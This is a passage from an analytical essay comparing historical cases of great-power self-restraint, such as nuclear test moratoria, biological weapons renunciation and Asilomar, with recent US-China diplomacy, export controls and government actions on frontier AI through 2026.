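On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished an intense series of tests, while the Americans were about to begin one. President Dwight Eisenhower was furious and went ahead with the American series. But he also told the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, to add tests to it in case he decided to stop afterwards. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) describes these events using declassified American records.

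Officials in Washington disagreed about the value of nuclear testing. The Pentagon thought that stopping would hurt the United States militarily. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, replied that a halt would preserve the country's lead in nuclear technology. Eisenhower seems to have cared more about the politics. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had told him that insisting on the right to test made the country look militaristic and took the pressure off Moscow.

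Each side also seemed able to check on the other. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, equal to 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October. Both sides then hurried to test before the deadline. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October, and two more after the deadline, in the first days of November. Eisenhower decided to overlook those two.

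In January 1959 James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, told him that data from the last American tests suggested the monitoring posts for a test ban could reliably detect underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons, more than the Hiroshima bomb. Washington therefore wanted many more posts and inspections, but Moscow regarded inspectors as spies. By February Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, was saying that the United States no longer expected an acceptable treaty and mainly wanted to avoid the blame for failure.

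The new data were misleading. According to the National Security Archive (2003), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the Geneva scientists had not badly underestimated how hard it was to tell a nuclear test from an earthquake. So the Americans lost confidence in the moratorium partly because of a scientific mistake.

The testing moratorium still lasted more than two years after that. When the agreed term ran out at the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but did not do so. But he had secretly approved some experiments with a nuclear yield of less than one pound of TNT, which McDonnell thinks violated at least the spirit of the moratorium. France, which had made no promise to refrain from testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

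American intelligence reported in April 1961 that the Soviet Union had probably not cheated, because getting caught would have done it too much political damage. But officials in the new Kennedy administration worried more and more that it would cheat later. The Americans usually asked for about 20 inspections a year, while the Soviets usually offered three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

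In June 1961 Khrushchev threatened West Berlin at a summit in Vienna and refused to accept more than three inspections. After returning home, John F. Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to end the talks so that the Soviets would be blamed. The Soviet Union settled that question by announcing on 30 August that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. Nobody can organise a series of nuclear tests in two days, so it must have prepared them while still observing the moratorium. The United States followed two weeks later with hastily arranged underground tests that taught it little.

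The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere from 1953 to 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962. Because testing surged both before and after the moratorium, the pause probably delayed tests more than it reduced their number.

But the talks did lead to a more durable agreement in August 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests, the only kind they could not agree how to check. The treaty was popular because radioactive fallout had frightened people around the world, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The US Senate approved it by 80 to 19. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but weapons development continued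 underground, and France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

### Nixon's renunciation and the Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The American programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The country destroyed its stockpile over the next three years and asked for nothing in return, which makes this one of the clearest cases of unilateral restraint by a great power.

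The United States gave up less than it might seem when it renounced biological weapons. Germs take days to make anyone ill, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. The United States could also threaten to answer a germ attack with its thousands of nuclear weapons. Because biological weapons are cheap, they would have been more useful to weaker countries than to a superpower, so the United States gained by making them less acceptable.

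The Soviet Union appeared to follow in 1971, when it dropped its opposition to a British proposal for a treaty banning biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, points out that American and Soviet negotiators removed two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and a system of inspections. A few months before countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a massive expansion of its programme.

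That programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, and an island in the Aral Sea for testing weapons outdoors. Several of its factories could together have begun producing thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order. By 1990 it had tested weapons for 13 agents. None of its delivery systems could reach the mainland United States apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg thinks the likely targets were Europe and China.

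Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, identifies six factors behind the Soviet decision, several of which had little to do with US actions. Officials in the existing biological weapons programme could argue for a better one. Leading biologists wanted money for genetic engineering and knew that the Politburo would pay more readily for weapons than for science. The armed forces tended to want any technology the West had, and planners thought that new germs might help in a war with the United States or China. A large civilian drug industry provided a cover story, and Soviet leaders had good reason to think they could keep the programme secret. The official papers on the decision are still classified, so Zilinskas relies mainly on interviews and memoirs by scientists who did not attend the meetings where the decision was made.

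American intelligence may have made matters worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim falsely that the United States was breaking its promise and secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House found out in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year.

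It is unclear how much harm the deception did. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who write that the deception may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. After interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg later concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. Both claims could be right, since a government that had already decided to cheat might still have made more anthrax because it thought the Americans were doing so.

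The West had little proof until October 1989, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. The American and British governments then raised the issue with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times in about a year. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it. The scientist Ken Alibek brought a draft of the official denial to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who told him that "none of what is written here is true", according to a presentation by CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

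Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to end it. Russia agreed to let American and British inspectors into its military laboratories, but talks on the details broke down in 1996 and the three main laboratories stayed closed to inspectors. Since Vladimir Putin took office, Russian officials have said the Soviet work was purely defensive.

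Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons did not lead the Soviet Union to give up its own. Yet the United States did not restart its programme, even after it learned that the Soviet Union had been cheating for almost two decades. It could safely keep its promise because the weapons had never been essential to its security.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

In the autumn of 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart, and some of its short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons were in republics that might soon become independent. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and dismantle all its ground forces' tactical nuclear weapons and remove those on surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later (Klotz, Koch and Miller, *Unfinished Business*, 2011). Bush and Yeltsin promised further cuts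 at the end of January 1992.

This was reciprocal restraint, but Bush moved before he had a deal. He had contacted Gorbachev beforehand and found him cautious but positive, according to Koch, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes bomber crews taxiing their aircraft off alert the morning after the speech. By that evening, for the first time in more than 30 years, no American bombers were on alert. In a later paper with the same title, Koch (2018) reports that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. By comparison, the START treaty on long-range weapons, which the two countries signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate.

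Restraint was easier because these weapons had become a burden. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe, had dissolved, so many American nuclear artillery shells could now hit only Germany or countries that wanted friendly relations. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, by Sokov and Potter, says that keeping control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus was a paramount Soviet concern. Washington shared that concern, and both governments had come to fear losing control of these weapons at least as much as they feared each other.

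Neither side could inspect the other's withdrawals. Specialists disagreed about whether the declarations were legally binding, and UNIDIR's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons* devotes a chapter to the question. By 1996 Russian officials were openly discussing whether to reverse the cuts if NATO expanded. Outside experts estimate that Russia still has 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads and the United States has perhaps 200. The US government has accused Russia of not fully keeping its promises.

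The United States also hedged by keeping the warheads for its sea-launched cruise missiles in storage, and it did not decide to retire them until 2010. In 2023, Congress ordered work on a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, and Russia said it had moved tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus. The restraint of 1991 is therefore weakening, but neither country has rebuilt anything like the tactical arsenal it had then.

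### Thirty years without great-power nuclear tests

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. Congress imposed the first nine months of the American halt, and President Bill Clinton then extended it voluntarily. He maintained it when China tested in 1993 and when France resumed testing in 1995. In 1961, by contrast, Soviet tests had led the United States to resume its own.

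One reason is that tests had become less valuable to the United States. It had already carried out more than 1,000 and could use the data in computer simulations to maintain its weapons. China had carried out 45, so a general return to testing would probably help China more. American officials also hoped that a ban would make it harder for new countries to develop the bomb. The National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge* traces this motive back to the first discussions of a ban.

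Cheating also became harder because a worldwide network of about 300 stations now monitors for explosions and airborne radioactive particles. It detected North Korea's first test in 2006, even though the explosion was smaller than one kiloton.

The voluntary ban on nuclear tests has worked better than the legal one. The major powers have avoided tests for three decades without a treaty in force that covers underground ones. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, and 179 countries have ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). But it can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

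That record is now in danger. In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume nuclear testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both countries deny. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that resuming tests would "erode decades of restraint" and could set off an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

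The argument is partly about very small or muffled explosions. A country can weaken the shock waves that reach distant instruments by setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity. American critics of the first moratorium worried about much the same trick. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes a recent American experiment that used ordinary explosives to learn how to spot such tests. Inspectors could settle some of these accusations by visiting a suspected site, but they have no right to until the treaty takes effect. For now they can only practise, and Kommersant reported in November 2026 that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were taking part in an inspection exercise in Namibia.

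None of the five powers had openly carried out a nuclear test by then. If one does, the others could probably justify following it more easily than going first.

### The pledge on anti-satellite missiles

In November 2021 Russia tested a ground-launched missile by destroying one of its own satellites. The test created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and the crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter. Five months later Vice President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of this kind.

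By late 2023, 37 countries, including the United States, had promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests. Most were American allies that had no anti-satellite missiles. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, and the last three did not make the promise. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all countries to stop such tests. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

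The United States gave up very little by pledging not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. It can keep its missiles, test them against empty points in space, develop lasers and jammers, and shoot down a satellite in a war. It had also shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite. Because it depends on satellites more than any other country, it has the most to lose from debris. Compliance is easy to check because radars and telescopes around the world can detect the fragments from a destructive test.

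No country carried out another destructive anti-satellite test in the three years after the pledge. That isn't strong evidence that the pledge worked, because such tests were already rare. China destroyed a satellite in 2007 and has not done so again, although it never promised to stop.

### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer might escape from a laboratory. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment, and to keep putting off the most dangerous ones.

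As far as anyone knows, researchers respected the pause, although nobody could check every laboratory. It was short, and scientists had a strong reason to cooperate, since politicians might have imposed harsher rules if they hadn't. In 1976 the US government turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents failed to happen. But Soviet scientists did not share Western biologists' openness and were starting to use the same technique to design weapons.

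The US government imposed the other pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious, and asked privately funded researchers to stop as well. Officials could easily enforce the pause on researchers who needed federal grants, but laboratories abroad with other funding could continue. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a system for reviewing risky proposals. Critics found the system too secretive and too narrow, and in May 2025 Trump ordered another halt.

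Both pauses gave people time to write safety rules, which is what supporters of a pause in AI want. As far as the people who paused knew, neither pause required a country to fall behind a military rival.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What stopped | Value to those who stopped | Did rivals follow? | Could anyone check? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | All nuclear tests | High, but disputed | Yes, though France tested | Partly | Collapsed after almost three years |
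| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | A whole class of weapons | Low | In public only | No | The US kept it; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991–92 | Most tactical weapons | Low | Yes, within days | No | Large cuts, now partly eroding |
| Test moratoria since the 1990s | Nuclear explosions | Low for the US, higher for China | Yes, by 1996 | Mostly | Under strain in 2026 |
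| Anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Destructive missile tests | Low | Allies did; Russia, China and India did not | Yes | Kept for at least three years |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Some experiments | Moderate | Apparently | Hardly | Safety rules replaced it |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Some federal funding | High for a few laboratories | Not a condition | Yes, for grants | A review system replaced it |

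In five of the table's seven cases, the side that held back either kept its promise for a long time or replaced it with rules, but this does not show that restraint usually works.

### The problem of choosing cases

These cases are famous, and people who study restraint tend to look for examples of it. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has searched much more widely. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that governments and others have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of promising technologies, including some that many people thought were inevitable. He has a preliminary list of about 160 possible cases, many of which he says need much more investigation.

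Such a list is good evidence against the claim that nobody ever gives up a useful technology. But we can't use it to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out failed attempts. If all 160 cases were real successes, the success rate would be 80 percent with 200 attempts but 8 percent with 2,000.

It is also hard to tell restraint from lack of interest. Electric cars had bad batteries in the early twentieth century, so fashion and politics may not fully explain why they lost to petrol cars. If a technology was too expensive or didn't work well, its absence is weak evidence that people can resist something they really want. Nixon's decision raises a similar problem, since the United States was giving up weapons it hardly needed.

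Secret cheating makes the record look better than it is. Someone writing in 1985 might well have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success. If the American accusations about secret nuclear tests are true, historians will have to revise their view of the present testing moratorium too.

McDonnell partly addresses the problem by choosing one success, one failure and one case that began as a success and then failed. He finds that nuclear cooperation between great powers tends to last when neither side thinks it will gain on the other, when leaders think years ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. But all three cases involve the same two countries in the 1950s and 1960s.

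The table also has too few cases to separate one cause from another. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, more than twice the number of cases. The pattern below is therefore only suggestive, though still better than reasoning from a favourite example.

### What lasting restraint had in common, and how far AI fits

The most common condition for restraint was that the country gave up something of little military value to it, often because it had another way to do the same job. The United States could threaten nuclear retaliation instead of using biological weapons, and run simulations instead of nuclear tests. Testing was much more valuable during the 1958 moratorium, when both superpowers were still developing new kinds of bombs, and that moratorium collapsed.

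Frontier AI as a whole does not meet this condition, because armed forces and companies expect to gain a great deal from it and have no substitute. Some uses of AI do meet it, such as the nuclear launch decisions covered by the Lima agreement. A promise to stop building more capable systems would be closer to the 1958 moratorium.

The best precedent for a larger sacrifice is probably 1991, when American and Soviet leaders decided that tactical nuclear weapons were dangerous to own, even though the weapons were as destructive as ever. Katzke and Futerman's argument for restraint depends on leaders coming to see superintelligence the same way. Bush and Gorbachev had the advantage of watching the danger develop in an actual country with warheads, whereas nobody has yet had to control a superintelligence.

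Restraint is easier to sustain when cheating is easy to detect, but it has sometimes lasted without easy detection. Nobody could check the withdrawals of 1991, and the United States kept its promise on biological weapons though it could not check on the Soviet Union. In both cases the side that held back could tolerate some cheating. When cheating could change the balance of power, as American officials feared in 1961, even an unfounded belief that cheating was easy to hide did serious damage to restraint.

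AI is more like biology than nuclear testing in that forbidden work can look much like permitted work. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons work behind a civilian drug industry, and a government could hide forbidden AI work behind a much larger civilian industry. But the biggest data centres are easier to find than a biological laboratory, because they need so much electricity and so many specialised chips.

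Reciprocity mattered most when a country had a lot to lose by holding back. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium needed both superpowers and ended as soon as one of them left. The United States could give up biological weapons alone, and it could continue its later test moratorium while France and China were still testing. With frontier AI, neither Washington nor Beijing seems willing to hold back alone. As in 1958, only two countries lead, which makes an agreement easier. But France and China showed that other countries could ignore an agreement between the leaders, and an AI agreement would also need private companies to join.

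The nuclear test moratorium also suggests that a pause in AI would need more than a starting date. Companies that knew about the pause in advance would have reason to rush their largest training runs, as both superpowers rushed their tests in 1958. During the pause they could keep buying chips and developing new methods, then use them all at once when it ended. If the pause allowed this, it might be followed by a burst of training like the burst of nuclear tests in 1961.

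Domestic support is harder to judge. Eisenhower and Kennedy both had to resist pressure from the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories to resume testing. Under two later limits on testing, the people who stood to lose from restraint got other work. The 1963 treaty met less resistance because the public feared fallout and Kennedy won over the military chiefs by promising to continue testing underground. Clinton's moratorium became easier to defend once the laboratories had a large budget for simulations.

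AI companies would be harder to compensate, because they earn money by selling the technology they would have to restrain. McNamara points out that AI experts are also closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked on government programmes. However, the heads of several leading AI companies asked for a slowdown in September 2026, whereas the weapons laboratories of the 1950s never asked Eisenhower to stop their testing. The executives' support would make restraint easier at home, but they did not persuade Trump, and a president who wants to race can count on other companies, investors and members of Congress to agree.

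## What governments have held back from in AI so far

Governments have made several promises about AI since 2023. Most are about its military uses, and none is a treaty. The promises that the United States and China have both accepted required little of them, and there is no public sign that either country cancelled a weapon or a training run because of one.

### Declarations on military AI

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first of three international summits on military AI. More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to use the technology responsibly. At the summit, the US State Department launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Countries that endorse it promise to check that their AI weapons are lawful, to test them, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves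 in unintended ways. They also promise to train the people who use these systems not to rely on them too much. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

The declaration has no legal force, and nobody checks whether countries comply. It also required little of the United States, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already required testing and human judgment over the use of force. The declaration was mainly an attempt to get other countries to adopt American practice. The first version included a call for countries to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but American officials removed it before opening the declaration to other countries.

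At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" that did include human control of nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it. Two months later, Xi and Biden agreed on almost the same point, so China probably objected to something else, perhaps making rules outside the UN.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed its declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China again did not sign, and neither did the United States, which had backed both earlier documents under Biden. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, said China would build AI into its armed forces but would not take part in an arms race.

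Geopolitechs takes its account of both countries' reasons from Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, so the American reasons are a Chinese journalist's interpretation. Jin thinks the United States feared that rules would slow its forces down and make it lose its lead, preferred to write rules with its allies rather than with China, and wanted to stay vague about how it uses autonomous weapons. Jin thinks China found phrases such as "responsible use" too vague, believed the declaration did nothing to offset the advantage of countries that started early, and wanted room to develop its own military AI while it was catching up.

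Jin adds that each country feared the other would sign and cheat, since secret military software is hard to inspect, and that each thought such general principles would achieve little. But the fear of cheating explains less than it seems to, because the declaration was voluntary and signatories could have kept doing nearly everything they already did. If the two leading powers would not sign even that, they would presumably be more reluctant to sign something stricter. China's wish for room to catch up is also hard to reconcile with its request that major powers restrain themselves.

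Governments have also made broader declarations about civilian AI. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Neither text included a request for any country to stop building anything.

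### The promise about nuclear weapons

The United States and China made a more specific commitment in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should continue to make nuclear launch decisions. Both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting, which makes it the clearest promise about military AI that they have made to each other.

The commitment by the United States and China to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions probably changed neither country's conduct. The United States had already stated in its 2022 nuclear strategy that it would keep a human involved in every step critical to a decision to launch, and there was no evidence that China planned to let a computer decide. The main gain was that China had now also committed to human control. This could reassure American officials a little, but they have no way to inspect Chinese command systems.

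The promise also leaves out much of what could go wrong. It covers the decision to use a weapon, but a president makes that decision with information from satellites, radars and analysts. If an AI system gave a false warning of incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, the promise would still have been kept, because a human made the decision.

### The Washington summit

The AI talks of autumn 2026 began as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two officials kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave AI one sentence and did not mention alerts.

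China's commerce ministry later called this the first dialogue on AI within the trade talks. Officials from the two governments had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but those talks did not lead to a regular series.

For several days it was unclear what the United States and China had agreed. Bessent said they had settled on a formal channel with an emergency line. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry on 24 September to confirm this, the spokesperson suggested asking the department responsible. The next day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said that the summit between Trump and Xi had ended without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. China published a matching text on 26 September.

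If an AI system launched a cyberattack by accident, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered it. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. The two militaries also agreed to sign a crisis-prevention memorandum "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

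Both countries can train, sell and deploy the same systems as before. They have agreed only to talk about the results, which is not restraint in the sense of giving something up. The Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, who saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

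A reporter suggested to China's foreign ministry that the new channel looked more like the American approach of narrow safety measures than China's preference for broad rules made by many countries. The spokesperson repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November. He said the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would have been a modest but practical step, since a better test makes a system safer no matter which country developed the test.

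Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent described their agreement on military decisions to CNBC. But neither Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) nor its longer report in Chinese mentions military AI. Both say Xi proposed that the two countries guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither mentions a session of the new dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or the incident channel. The two leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for relations in general.

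For September, by contrast, there are two official texts, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The wording of the two meetings compares as follows:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| September: subject of the dialogue | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
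| September: next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| September: channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| November: human control | Humans "always be involved in any military decisions" | AI "always remains under human control" |
| November: autonomous military action | No autonomy "for major military actions" | Nothing |
| November: form | A television interview | A state news agency's report |

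The September texts are nearly identical apart from their name for AI. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. When a reporter asked about this, China's foreign ministry said only, in a statement carried by Xinhua, that it respected the American wording. In the Chinese report on Shenzhen, Xi uses the usual term for AI and Trump uses "super intelligence".

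The term "super intelligence" could matter if anyone ever relied on the text. The Trump administration uses it for all AI, but most researchers use it for systems far beyond human ability. A government that wanted to avoid its obligations could argue that they don't cover an ordinary targeting program because it is not superintelligent.

Bessent's word is the only evidence so far for an understanding on military decisions, about which China has said nothing. He may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into a military agreement, just as the American claim about the name went further than anything China confirmed. But China also declined to confirm the incident channel in September, then confirmed it two days later. Xi could easily have accepted Bessent's version in private, since China has asked for human control of weapons for years.

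It is also unclear what Bessent thinks the leaders agreed. In the same interview, which AsiaOne reported, he described it in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.
- Neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

The first would apply to a drone choosing which truck to hit. The second might not, if one truck is too small to count as a major target. The third would allow a president to order a war and then let drones choose every target, because a human would have launched the operation. This third one would forbid almost nothing, since no government is likely to let a computer start a war on its own.

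### AI in the Iran war

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, about three weeks after it declined to sign the A Coruña declaration. Maven, a targeting system built by the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is at least one target every 86 seconds on average. People had to make decisions quickly at that rate, though not necessarily within 86 seconds each, because many teams can work at once.

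One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such systems, but that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike.

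In the 2023 declaration, the United States promised to train its forces not to trust AI too much. If the reports about the strike are right, the promise evidently did not prevent that mistake. The Shenzhen understanding would not have prevented it either, because humans were already involved.

Chinese officials criticised the American use of AI in March, after the US Defense Department had reportedly demanded unrestricted access to technology companies' AI. Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry, warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and said that a future like the one in *The Terminator* could one day arrive, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no comparable evidence about what its own forces would do.

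### Export controls on both sides

The two governments also kept restricting each other's access to technology while they talked. Shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a White House memo accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has since loosened some limits, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, and tightened others. In November 2026, it restricted remote access to chips three days before Trump met Xi. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China wanted to build its own chips, and that China was probably many years behind.

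China proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use the model through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

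China's commerce ministry said that one purpose of its draft export controls was to prevent misuse, and American officials also defend their chip controls on security grounds. Refusing to sell a dangerous technology is a form of restraint, and a country's companies lose money by it, but neither set of controls limits what the country builds or uses at home. The American controls aim to keep a rival behind, and the Chinese draft would at least keep valuable technology out of foreign hands. China had objected to export controls at the UN a year before the draft.

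Export controls are better evidence of how much each country values AI than of restraint. In earlier cases of lasting restraint, governments mostly gave up weapons they did not much need, but Washington and Beijing plainly think they need advanced chips and models.

### When Washington held back American models

In June 2026 the US government delayed some frontier AI, but the AI belonged to American companies. An executive order that month called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Under the order, companies would not need a licence.

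The government then went further than the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice, regardless of the order's wording.

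These measures changed behavior more than any of the international declarations did. Two of the world's most capable models were off the market for 19 days, and the developer of a third initially gave access to fewer people than it could have.

This is arguably self-restraint by a state. No treaty obliged the United States to act, and it delayed products that were helping it stay ahead. The US government similarly restrained scientists who mostly did not work for it when it paused gain-of-function research in 2014.

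But that pause stopped experiments, whereas the June measures only affected who could use a finished model and when. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep training better ones. The government also benefited from early access, which lets officials study a model's abilities before the public or a foreign government can. The Chinese government might see a powerful model that only American officials can access more as a secret weapon than as a sign of restraint.

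The US government did little to correct that impression. It did not ask China to take a similar step, and in early November it was still refusing to release information about the testing arrangement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). So the June measures are best described as domestic rules on when companies may release their models. They would be closer to great-power self-restraint if the government also limited its own use of such models or stopped companies from training more capable ones.

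The measures showed that an American president can take a frontier model off the market quickly without a new law from Congress. A government that agreed to a pause with China would need a similar power over training. That power would be harder to use because companies train models in private, months before there is a product to withdraw.

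## How AI companies' voluntary limits have held up

A government that agreed to slow AI down would have to slow the companies that develop it, so how well those companies keep their own promises is some evidence of how hard a national promise would be to keep. Companies' promises have also been more specific than governments'. Several companies have named AI abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that would require them to add safeguards or stop. Falling behind is less dangerous for a great power than for a company, but a government that relies on its AI companies for economic and military strength will feel much of the same pressure.

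### How companies scored on their early promises

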